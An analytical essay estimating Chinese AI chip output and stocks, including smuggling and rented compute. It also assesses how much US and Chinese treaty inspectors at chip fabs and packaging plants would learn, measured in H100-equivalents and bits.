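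The figure of 200,000 looks much too low as a count of all the Ascend chips Huawei sold. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's AI processor revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. Sales of 200,000 chips would imply an average price of $37,500, about what Nvidia charges for a B200. Sales of 805,000 would imply $9,300, close to the $8,500 that Epoch AI derives for the main chip of Huawei's Chinese rival Cambricon. This is only a rough test, because the revenue may include whole servers and doesn't come from audited accounts. But the lower count would fit only if server sales made up most of that revenue.

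### Where the estimates really disagree

The totals from Bernstein and SemiAnalysis differ by only 15%, but the firms disagree about which chips Huawei shipped. Bernstein estimates equal numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs, while SemiAnalysis estimates 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs. The mix matters because a 910C is more than twice as powerful as a 910B. The conversions in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* imply about 0.34 H100-equivalents (H100e) for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C. At those rates, Bernstein's chips come to about 390,000 H100e and SemiAnalysis's to about 550,000, over 40% more.

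Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100 equivalents for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The top of that interval is 1.4 times the bottom, the same ratio as in its intervals for Nvidia's B200. That is surprisingly narrow for a company that publishes no AI chip revenue, and the total implied by Bernstein's mix of chips falls outside the interval.

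The dispute over how many dies SMIC made is much larger. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" in 2025. That is 2.5 million dies if the figures count chips, but McGuire takes them to mean 1.5 million dies. He also raises the possibility that SMIC made few or no 910-series chips. As evidence he cites Huawei's product plan, in which the 950 models due in 2026 have less processing power than the 910C. A company that could make 910Cs in large numbers in China would have little reason to follow them with a weaker chip.

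That inference is suggestive but not conclusive, because Huawei may have accepted lower peak speed in return for a chip that suits its customers' models better. Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR as the only Chinese AI processor that supports FP8, a compressed number format that makes running a model cheaper. Counting finished chips can't settle the matter either, because the TSMC stock could account for all of them.

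The people giving the figures also have interests. Kessler was answering lawmakers who feared that export controls were failing, and a low figure for Huawei helped his case. Two days earlier, according to a headline cited by the House Select Committee on China, Chinese state media had quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements. Each side had a reason to make Huawei look weak. SemiAnalysis also argued for strict controls but gave a much higher figure, so a preference for controls does not by itself explain the low estimates.

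### The figures for 2026

The newest reports of Huawei's plans give much higher figures than earlier forecasts based on its supplies. In 2025 Bloomberg's sources expected 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. The two figures are compatible because each 910C uses two dies, so 600,000 would use 1.2 million. The 1.6 million includes dies already in stock, so it does not measure SMIC's output for 2026.

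By July 2026, the Wall Street Journal's sources expected about 1.5 million Huawei AI chips that year, twice the 2025 number, with half from the new 950 series. Tom's Hardware gives a similar target of 750,000 for the 950PR and says full-scale shipments were due only in the second half of the year. It reports that Huawei expects AI processor revenue to rise by 60%, to $12 billion. If the number of chips doubles, the average price must fall by a fifth, from about $10,000 to $8,000. A cheaper mix of models could explain that, but the 950PR's price had reportedly risen by about 20%.

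The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a much lower estimate, which David Feith cited in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. It estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Like H100e, B300-equivalents measure computing power rather than the number of chips. If the unit compares 8-bit speeds, one B300-equivalent equals about 2.5 H100e, so Huawei's range is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e.

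The forecasts still disagree when converted to the same unit. Those based on supply imply a decline in Huawei's output, while people who know its plans describe a doubling. If the 750,000 Huawei chips outside the 950 series are all 910Cs, they alone come to about 575,000 H100e. The Institute for Progress range instead implies a fall from Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 H100e for 2025. SemiAnalysis had also expected output to fall once the foreign parts ran out, and its forecast of 250,000–300,000 910Cs, or about 190,000–230,000 H100e, is within the Institute's range.

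The Commerce Department did not resolve this when Kessler returned to Congress on 14 July 2026. His written testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) has no figure for Huawei or for Chinese chip production. In it, he asks for more money and staff, including an increase in overseas enforcement officials from 25 to 65. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* covers the questioning about Nvidia exports and smuggling, and reports no new estimate either. The ceiling of 200,000 for 2025 appears to be the department's latest public number.

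At its annual conference in September, Huawei brought forward the release of the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, by nine months. It also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The shortage doesn't favour either forecast, because Huawei could double its output and still not meet demand.

### Whether processors or memory set the limit

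Patel and colleagues argue that memory is the main limit on China's AI chip output. By their account, Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly to China, including 7 million in the month or so between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Once this stockpile runs out, Huawei must rely on CXMT, China's main memory maker, which Patel and colleagues expected to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026.

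They calculate that if memory were plentiful, Huawei's output would rise from 805,000 to 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025, and from 300,000 to over 5 million in 2026. They also point out that Chinese negotiators in trade talks asked for looser controls on HBM, but not for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. That is useful evidence, because the Chinese government presumably knows which shortage is hurting its companies. But negotiators may also ask for what they think they can get, and lithography machines would have been a harder request.

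Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, instead told investors that a lack of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main limit on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, according to 聯合新聞網. DeepSeek works closely with Huawei, so Liang may have good information, but a customer who can't get enough chips doesn't necessarily know which part is missing. Bloomberg's sources attributed some of the shortage to a third step, the packaging that joins the 910C's two dies.

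The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is hard to reconcile with the memory forecast. Those chips would need 12 million memory stacks, at eight each. Even if every Ascend chip shipped in 2024 and 2025 had used eight stacks, about 2.5 million of the 13 million foreign stacks would remain, before any use by other Chinese designers. CXMT's 2 million would bring the total to 4.5 million stacks, enough for about 560,000 chips.

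Several things could explain the gap. CXMT may have expanded faster than SemiAnalysis expected, which SemiAnalysis called possible. Huawei wants to make its own memory and may have begun to. The 950 may need fewer memory stacks than the 910C, or smugglers may have brought in more foreign ones. Huawei may also miss its target, the only one of these outcomes in which SemiAnalysis's forecast would still hold.

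Liang and SemiAnalysis could also both be right at different times, because SMIC's fabs would become the limit again once CXMT made enough memory.

### How opaque Chinese production is

Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, publishes its production and sales figures. According to its annual report, it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, so about 10,000 went into inventory.

The report doesn't separate Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, from its cheap processors for small devices, so Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate how many of each were sold. It estimates that these processors sold for about 471 yuan each in 2024 and assumes the same price for 2025. Their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan then implies about 7,200 processors, which leaves 110,000 Siyuan 590s. If the assumed price were wrong by half, the number of 590s would change by only a few percent.

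The estimate for 2024 is slightly less certain. Cambricon's reported growth rate implies that it made about 25,000 chips of all kinds that year, and Epoch AI counts them all as 590s. Independent estimates of 25,000–26,000 support that total, as do data on Cambricon's largest customer, probably ByteDance, which provided 79% of revenue and reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips.

The total computing power of Cambricon's chips is less certain than their number. Epoch AI rates the Cambricon 590 at 0.26 H100e, based on a reported 8-bit speed. A 16-bit figure attributed to a presentation by Cambricon's co-founder would imply about 0.35 H100e if the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, as AI chips often are. Inspectors who counted every chip leaving the plant would still need to test some of them to learn how fast they are.

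ChinaTalk also gives figures for eight designers besides Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000 and Hygon 160,000. Smaller firms such as Enflame, Iluvatar and Moore Threads have shipped tens of thousands each. Some of these companies plan to list on a stock exchange, and their prospectuses could disclose sales and shipments in more detail.

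Together with Cambricon, these designers have shipped almost as many chips as Huawei, about 1.2 million against 1.25 million. But most of their chips are weak, so they provide only 23% of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's total for Chinese designers. The other 77% is Huawei's, and it comes from the analysts' estimates above. Company reports support the numbers for some smaller firms, but ChinaTalk cites such reports as the reason it considers the whole total fairly reliable. Its 90% interval for the total runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e.

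Official statistics don't show how many AI chips Chinese factories have produced. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations) at the end of 2025. The figure is quoted without a number format. It equals about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or about 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. It would also measure capacity installed in China, presumably including foreign chips, rather than Chinese production.

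Huawei and the advanced lines at SMIC are therefore the most opaque parts, and disclosures by SMIC's other customers reveal little about those lines. At the yields in the worked example, and assuming two dies per chip, Cambricon's entire 2025 output would have needed fewer than 700 wafers a month, or between 1% and 2% of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis attributes to SMIC.

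## What inspectors at a chip plant would and would not learn

Inspectors inside SMIC's advanced fabs could see most of the numbers that analysts of Huawei's output now have to guess, including how many wafers the fabs start, how many of those carry AI chips and how many dies work. Chinese inspectors at TSMC would learn less because they would already know more. Neither group would learn how much AI computing power the other country has. Inspectors can see only what a plant is making now, and most of the uncertainty about China's computing power concerns chips that no Chinese plant made.

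### What each observation would settle

Inspectors would probably want six kinds of information, some of which would be news to only one side.

| Observation | Unknown it settles | New to Washington, at Chinese plants | New to Beijing, at US-side plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | How busy the fab is | Yes | Barely |
| Tool counts | The most the fab could make | Yes | Barely |
| Product mix | Share of wafers that carry AI chips, and which chips | Yes | Yes |
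| Yield records | Share of dies that work | Yes | Yes, but Beijing hardly needs them |
| Packaged output | Number of finished chips | Yes | Partly |
| Shipping logs | First buyer of each chip | Yes | Yes |

Knowing the number of wafer starts would settle the argument over SMIC's advanced capacity. Beijing would learn little from that number at TSMC, because so few of the advanced wafers carry AI chips. Even Washington's estimate of chip production would narrow only a little, because wafer starts are just one term in the production formula. In the worked example for the 910C, four independent errors of 20% gave a range spanning a factor of 2.25. Knowing wafer starts exactly would cut that to about 2.0, and knowing the product mix exactly as well would cut it to about 1.8.

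A tool count gives only a ceiling on output, but it could also help Washington find other plants. Foreign toolmakers know how many machines they have sold to Chinese buyers. If inspectors recorded the serial number of every foreign lithography machine in the declared fabs, any machine sold to China but missing from their records would have to be in storage, scrapped or in an undeclared plant. Patel and colleagues describe Huawei as having its own network of tools and fabs, so many machines could be missing. The check will weaken if Chinese fabs switch to Chinese machines. Beijing would learn much less from counting TSMC's tools, because Western AI chip output is far below the limit those tools set.

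The product mix is hard for either side to see from outside. At SMIC, only an inspector who can see the wafers or the fab's production schedule can tell how many wafers carry Ascend dies and how many carry phone processors. The inspector should be able to identify the dies fairly easily by comparing them with those in a chip that someone has bought and opened. Beijing would also learn from a count by product, which would remove the likely errors in mix and price behind Epoch AI's low estimate for Blackwell and would help even more with Google's TPUs.

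Yield records are useful mainly for detecting cheating. In the worked example, the fab prints 360,000 AI dies a month and half of them work. If its managers reported a yield of 40%, they could record 36,000 good dies a month as scrap and send them to an undeclared packaging line. Those dies would make 14,400 finished chips, a fifth of the plant's real monthly output. Inspectors would therefore have to test some of the dies themselves and track the scrap. TSMC guards its yields as a trade secret, but Beijing does not need them if it can count finished chips.

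The count of finished chips is the most useful single observation, because it already reflects wafer starts, product mix, yield and memory supply, and it includes chips made with parts from elsewhere. SMIC's wafer records would not include any Ascend chip that Huawei built from its stock of TSMC dies. Records from China's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) plants would have a similar gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but that includes chips with stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory or slower substitutes. With Chinese HBM alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Inspectors would see the foreign memory at the packaging lines, where it goes into chips, but not at China's HBM plants.

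With a packaging count, Beijing would no longer have to rely on guesses about price. The count would help little with Nvidia's total, which outsiders already estimate well, but more with Amazon's.

Shipping logs would give both governments new information, but they usually record only the first buyer. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the United States, shows how much such logs can leave out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia told US officials Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually had. If Nvidia's own figures for one large customer can be that far off, a log at the packaging plant won't show where the chips are a year later.

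### Plants that nobody has declared

Inspectors can confirm that a declared plant makes what its owner claims, but no number of visits to declared plants can rule out an undeclared one elsewhere.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that China has an undeclared plant making AI chips. Its intelligence agencies search with satellites and other national technical means, and the search is good enough to find such a plant 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the plant exists falls to:

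(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9%

A second, equally good search using different methods would lower it to about 4%. Perfect counts at every declared plant would not change it unless they also revealed missing machines or materials.

A chip plant is hard to hide, but China could list one as a maker of car chips and secretly make AI chips there. Satellite images would not show the difference. The draft treaty addresses this by covering plants that "might be" making AI chips. The United States would then want access to a large part of China's chip industry, and the two countries would have to agree on what counts as grounds for suspicion.

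Inspectors could also track the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need. If they followed it from the memory plant to the packaging line, they would notice if any went missing, but not if the hidden line used old foreign stock. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and list chip production among the things these methods could check. A secret fab would need hundreds of skilled workers. Any of them might talk, though a Chinese engineer who did so would be taking a very serious risk.

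Inspectors can also be fooled at the places they do visit. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers made by the American company Supermicro to China. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, the indictment describes replica servers meant to deceive inspectors. The defendants have not been convicted, and counting servers in a warehouse is different from watching a production line, but a government could also try to deceive inspectors with replica equipment.

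Undeclared plants are a bigger problem for Washington than for Beijing. A sizable hidden plant in the West would leave gaps in the published accounts of several listed companies. China's chip supply chain offers few such public records, so even after identical inspections, Washington would probably have more reason to worry about plants it hadn't seen.

### Chips made before the inspectors arrive

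Inspectors observe a flow of new chips, while an agreement would limit the use of the whole stock. The two are related by simple addition:

stock today = stock when inspections began + chips added since − chips lost or scrapped

Even perfect inspections would measure only new production, so uncertainty about the existing stock would remain. ChinaTalk estimates the stock of Chinese-designed chips at between 560,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e). If inspectors then counted exactly 600,000 H100e a year for two years, the range would become 1.76 million to 2.3 million, ignoring scrapped chips. The gap would still be 540,000 H100e, but the high estimate would be only 1.3 times the low one, down from nearly twice. The uncertainty about the original stock therefore matters less as the total grows.

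The last term is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's totals don't subtract chips that have burned out, and a government could hide working chips by reporting them as broken, so inspectors would have to see the broken chips.

Plant records could show some of the past production. A fab normally logs every batch of wafers and a packaging plant logs its tests, so inspectors could ask for several years of files and compare them with purchases of chemicals, wafers and memory. Forging all of these consistently would be difficult, though less so for a state that owns or directs several of the companies than for a single firm. The state would also have years to prepare during negotiations. Even accurate SMIC files would not cover the dies that Huawei obtained from Taiwan.

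This limit also affects the two sides unequally, because Beijing can look back through years of Nvidia's accounts while Washington has nothing similar for Huawei. The better way to count old chips is to inspect the places where they are now, which are data centres for chips already in use.

### Plants in Taiwan and South Korea

If each government opened only the plants on its own soil, Washington would get access to SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and China's packaging lines, which make up nearly all of China's domestic chain. Beijing would get very little. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that TSMC manufactures and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and that a chip may go through several rounds of testing, sometimes with extra trips, before it reaches a data centre. The memory comes largely from South Korea.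 An equal right to inspect domestic plants would worsen the existing gap in knowledge, because the side that knows less about its rival would gain a lot and the other almost nothing.

Useful access for Beijing would therefore require Taiwan's consent as well as South Korea's. Company records could partly substitute for that access. Nvidia, which has its head office in California, has to know how many finished chips it receives from TSMC. If inspection rights covered chip designers' books as well as plants, Chinese inspectors could see output by product without leaving the United States. They would again have to trust American records, but those records would include chip counts.

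Inspecting only plants in China would leave a gap for Washington too, because some Chinese companies have their chips made abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule, issued on 16 November 2026, that stops foreign foundries and packagers from using self-certification to clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have reportedly begun to pause shipments to customers including ByteDance and Baidu. Nobody yet knows how many AI chips were cleared this way. If the pause lasts, more designers will have to compete for SMIC's wafers, and inspections in China will cover more of Chinese companies' chip supply.

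### How much of the uncertainty lies in Chinese plants

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of the AI computing power available to China can be used to quantify what fab inspections would miss. It divides that computing power into four sources, given here in thousands of H100e.

| Source | Estimate | 90% interval | Width | Share of summed widths | Share of squared widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904 | 560–1,100 | 540 | 18% | 9% |
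| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 | 175 | 6% | 1% |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 193.5–1,345 | 1,151.5 | 38% | 43% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026 | 600–1,800 | 1,200 | 39% | 47% |
| Total | 2,842 | 1,748.5–4,815 | 3,066.5 | | |

If inspections gave Washington perfect knowledge of everything Chinese plants had ever made, the first range would disappear, and the combined width of the ranges would fall by about 18%, from 3,066,500 to 2,526,500.

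ChinaTalk gives 1.8 million to 4.8 million as its 90% interval for the total, which is the sum of the four low ends and the four high ends, apart from rounding. Adding the ends like this assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the right quantities to add are variances. The variance is a standard measure of spread that grows with the square of a range's width, so the squared widths can stand in for it:

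540² ÷ (540² + 175² + 1,151.5² + 1,200²) ≈ 9%

On this assumption, the total range is about 1.76 million wide, and perfect knowledge of Chinese plants would narrow it by only 5%, to about 1.67 million. This calculation is rough because the ranges for smuggled and rented chips extend much further above the estimate than below it.

The true share could be higher than 9%, because errors on smuggled and rented chips may partly offset each other. A chip that analysts count as rented in Malaysia may have been smuggled to Shanghai, but it adds to China's computing power either way, so the mistake doesn't change the total. Rented chips could also arguably be left out, because a treaty that covered every large data centre would count them in the country where they are. Without them, Chinese-designed chips would account for 29% of the summed widths and 18% of the variance.

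But "perfect knowledge" is a generous assumption. ChinaTalk attributes its range for Chinese-designed chips mainly to uncertainty about their speed, especially that of Huawei's chips, and only partly to uncertainty about their number. A plant inspector who counted chips without testing them would remove only the smaller part of the uncertainty. Much of the stock was also made before any inspection.

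A second ChinaTalk analysis started from demand and also reached 2.8 million H100e, but it does little to narrow the range. ChinaTalk estimated that China's AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100e and assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million. The plausible share runs from 10% to 30%, which would put the total from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

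The table's widest range is for rented chips, and Chinese secrecy about production explains little of it. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The US government could demand the answer without a treaty. Much of the other rented computing power is in a few places. Of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, about 94% is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, although untracked chips could be anywhere.

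More recent estimates give higher totals. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing a study by the Institute for Progress, puts the computing power available to China at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, about 1 million of it rented, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. In ChinaTalk's own November model, rented chips provide roughly a fifth of the total, down from over a third in April. The percentages in the table therefore apply only to early 2026. If Huawei doubles its output as planned, the share of China's computing power that fab inspectors could verify will probably rise.

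### How many chips smugglers have moved

Chinese plants have no part in making smuggled Nvidia chips, so even the best inspection of those plants would not reveal them. Estimates of how many chips are smuggled depend on a few court cases, press investigations and a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100e is the sum of estimates for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, which gave a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk combined the two years' ranges by adding the low ends together and the high ends together, as it did for the overall total. If the errors for the two years were independent, the range for smuggled chips would be about a quarter narrower, and Chinese production would account for 12% of the total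 variance instead of 9%. But an analyst who underestimates smuggling in one year may well do so in the next.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averages two methods:

- Working from the export side, Epoch AI lists alleged cases of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100e, discounts those that may be false or exaggerated, and scales up for cases that nobody has detected. The result is about 530,000.
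- Working from the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers on the grey market by the volume each one handles, and adds chips that buyers import for themselves. This gives about 700,000.

The two methods give fairly similar estimates, but both have very wide ranges. The main unknown on the export side is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts this at about 25%, with a range of 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a footnote. If 100,000 H100e of smuggling had been detected, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 125,000 H100e, and a rate of 10% would imply a million.

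Epoch AI and ChinaTalk are closer on the number of chips, with medians of 466,000 and 378,000, than on the total in H100e, because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were powerful Blackwells. Using Epoch AI's smuggling range in the table instead of ChinaTalk's slightly lowers the share of Chinese-designed chips, to 17% of the summed widths and 8% of the variance.

The Supermicro case, at about 141,000 H100e, and the Megaspeed case, at about 111,000, make up almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list of allegations. Both figures are uncertain. Diario TI points out that the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case is the value of what an intermediary bought, while the shipments that prosecutors specifically describe as diverted to China were worth about $510 million. If the chips were of the same kind, $510 million would correspond to only about 29,000 H100e. Epoch AI accounts for this in its model by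 assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted, because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China.

News reports in November 2026 did not help settle the Megaspeed figure. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that the company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit and could not find the other 50,000. It later said it had accounted for "substantially" all the chips by visiting more warehouses, but did not give a number. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

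The audit found a gap of 50,000 between chips imported and chips on hand. These may not be the same 50,000 chips that are missing from Nvidia's count of sales through partners, so adding the two figures or treating them as one would be a guess. Stanciuc also reports Malaysian trade records of at least 17,544 Nvidia chips arriving at Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped supplying the company.

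Grunewald also mentions a much larger allegation. Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive said she had helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That one network would account for about half of Epoch AI's median count for all smuggling through 2025. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases or when all of them took place, so the claim is a reason to take the upper half of Epoch AI's range seriously, but not yet to replace the estimate.

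There are also signs that the detection rate is low. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that studies illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments in trade records from 2023 to 2025, worth only $13.4 million in total, and said its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports claims that cases "died inside" the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls. If so, the public cases are a smaller share of the real total than they would be under normal enforcement.

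Legal sales have also become harder to follow, because the number of chips approved for sale can differ from the number delivered. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), US chipmakers have permission to sell about 880,000 of their less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of the main model, the H200, have entered mainland China since Washington allowed those sales in December 2025.

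Inspectors are more likely to find smuggled chips in data centres than in fabs. Bloomberg's reporters, for example, traced 22 servers with restricted Nvidia chips from a Singapore buyer to a company in Shanghai, checking the serial numbers with someone familiar with the original sale (Business Today, *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*). A treaty inspectorate could do the same at scale if it had a list of serial numbers from the packaging plants in Taiwan and access to data centres in China. Washington would then learn more about China's stock from the records of the US side's own supply chain than from another visit to SMIC.

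Washington has started to collect some of this information on its own. The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers to identify who is using their chips, and Nvidia says it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to run a tool that verifies its chips' location. Neither measure will recover chips that disappeared years ago. But if the rule halved the range for rented chips, Chinese production would account for about 15% of the remaining variance instead of 9%, so fab inspections would be more valuable to Washington.

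## Measuring which side learns more

Which government learns more from identical inspections depends on how one measures learning. Washington's uncertainty would probably shrink more than Beijing's as a percentage of each side's initial uncertainty. Beijing's would shrink more in number of chips, because the Western stock is so large that even a small percentage of it is many chips.

### Counting knowledge in bits

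Suppose a government has a 90% interval for its rival's stock of AI chips, and inspections narrow it. The information gain is:

information gain = log₂(old width ÷ new width)

The unit is the bit. A gain of one bit halves the width of the range, two bits reduce it to a quarter, and three bits to an eighth. If a government learns nothing from inspections, the width stays the same and the gain is zero.

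The widths are on a logarithmic scale:

width = ln(top of range ÷ bottom of range)

On this scale, a range of 1–2 million chips is as wide as a range of 10–20 million, because the top of each range is twice the bottom. This suits chip estimates because their errors multiply together.

Gains from successive inspections add up, so halving a range twice gives two bits. The unit of computing power doesn't affect the gain, since converting from H100-equivalents (H100e) to B300-equivalents divides both ends of the range by the same number. If the estimate follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale before and after an inspection, the gain equals the fall in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

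### A worked example

Washington's starting estimate of the stock of Chinese-designed chips is ChinaTalk's 90% interval, 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. Beijing's starting estimate of the Western stock is about 20 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's estimate of total sales through 2025. Removing Huawei's chips from that total would lower it by only about 3.5%.

The remaining figures are assumptions. Beijing's starting range is 10% either side of 20 million, and inspections leave each government with a range of 5% either side of the true figure.

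| | Washington, on Chinese-designed chips | Beijing, on Western chips |
|---|---|---|
| Range before | 560,000–1.1 million H100e | 18–22 million H100e |
| Logarithmic width before | 0.675 | 0.201 |
| Logarithmic width after | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Information gain | 2.75 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Width in H100e before | 540,000 | 4 million |
| Width in H100e after | 90,000 | 2 million |
| Reduction in H100e | 450,000 | 2 million |

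Washington's range becomes almost seven times narrower, while Beijing's only halves. In absolute terms, though, Beijing's range shrinks by 2 million H100e, more than four times as much as Washington's. That reduction is larger than Washington's entire initial range, so no inspection of Chinese-designed chips could match it.

Bits are the better measure of how precise an estimate is relative to its size. The reduction in uncertainty measured in H100e is more useful to a government worried about how much computing power the other side could be hiding.

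Plant inspections alone would take years to bring Washington to ±5%, because they count new chips and don't reduce the uncertainty about old ones. Washington's starting gap of 540,000 H100e would equal ±5% only when China's stock reached 5.4 million. If inspectors counted production perfectly, that would take about seven and a half years at a constant 600,000 H100e a year, or a little over three if production started at that rate and doubled every year.

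Beijing would reach ±5% much sooner than Washington. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, sales would rise from 10 million H100e in 2025 to roughly 25 million in 2026, and the Western stock would be 45 million at the end of 2026. If Chinese inspectors had counted all of the 2026 chips perfectly, the remaining uncertainty would be the original gap of 4 million, which is narrower than the 4.5 million spanned by ±5% of the stock. Washington could catch up only by also counting old chips in data centres.

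### What changes if Beijing knows more or less

The assumed ±10% determines Beijing's gain. The table below varies that assumption and keeps everything else the same, including Washington's gain of 2.75 bits and 450,000 H100e.

| Beijing's starting range | Beijing's gain in bits | Reduction in H100e | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 0 | 0 | Washington on both measures |
| ±6% | 0.26 | 400,000 | Washington on both measures |
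| ±10% | 1.00 | 2 million | Washington in bits, Beijing in chips |
| ±20% | 2.02 | 6 million | Washington in bits, Beijing in chips |
| ±40% | 3.08 | 14 million | Beijing on both measures |

Measured in chips, the side that learns more changes when Beijing's range before inspections is about ±6.1%. That range is only 1.1 percentage points wider on each side than it will be after inspections, and 1.1% of 20 million, counted on both sides, is about 450,000 chips. Measured in bits, the change comes at about ±32.5%, where the top of Beijing's range is 1.96 times the bottom, the same ratio as in Washington's. Between those two points, one side learns more in chips and the other learns more in bits.

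Most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two, or ±33%. If China knew the Western total no more precisely than that, the two governments would gain almost exactly the same number of bits of information, and the argument that equal inspection rights favour the United States would fail.

Errors on different chips partly cancel, though, so the total should be better known than its parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates the computing power of Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, or about ±18%. Suppose that Nvidia's chips account for 12 million of the 20 million and are known to ±10%, a little wider than the 7–8% by which Epoch AI's model missed Nvidia's own figures, and that the remaining 4 million are known only to ±33%. If the three errors are independent, the total is uncertain by just under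 10%. If all three are in the same direction, the total is uncertain by 16%, and Beijing gains about 1.7 bits, which is still less than Washington gains.

These figures may misstate how much Washington already knows, because they use ChinaTalk's public range and the US government's own range is not public. If American intelligence agencies already know the Chinese stock to within 10%, both governments gain one bit of information. Outsiders cannot check this, and US negotiators would have a reason to understate what they know.

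The definition of a chip stock can matter as much as the inspections. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take a quarter to go from sale to operation. The difference of 4 million is as wide as Beijing's starting range. Two honest officials could disagree by that much if only one of them counts chips that have been sold but aren't running yet.

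A 90% interval can also leave out an undeclared plant. Suppose such a plant would have added 30% to China's stock, and visits to declared plants give Washington no evidence of whether it exists. If the chance that it exists is 4%, Washington gains about 2.5 bits from the visits. If the chance is 9%, it gains only about 1.2, not much more than Beijing gains. Both figures assume bell curves on the logarithmic scale. A 90% interval excludes the most extreme 5% at each end, so a 4% possibility barely affects its width, but a 9% one makes it much wider. A negotiator should therefore ask for the chance of a hidden plant separately from the number of bits.

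Washington's 2.75 bits also concern only Chinese-designed chips. China's total computing power includes imported, smuggled and rented chips as well. Perfect knowledge of the Chinese-designed part would give Washington only about 0.1 bits about that total if the errors are independent, and about 0.4 bits if they all go in the same direction.

### Why equal accuracy requires unequal gains

In the example, both governments finish at ±5%, so their final knowledge is equal. Washington gains more bits only because it started with a wider range. The difference between the two gains is:

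log₂(Washington's old width ÷ Beijing's old width) = log₂(0.675 ÷ 0.201) = 1.75 bits

Washington gains 1.75 bits more than Beijing whether both finish at ±5% or at ±1%, because the final width cancels out of the formula. Making the inspections more or less thorough for both sides therefore does not change the difference, as long as both still finish equally sure.

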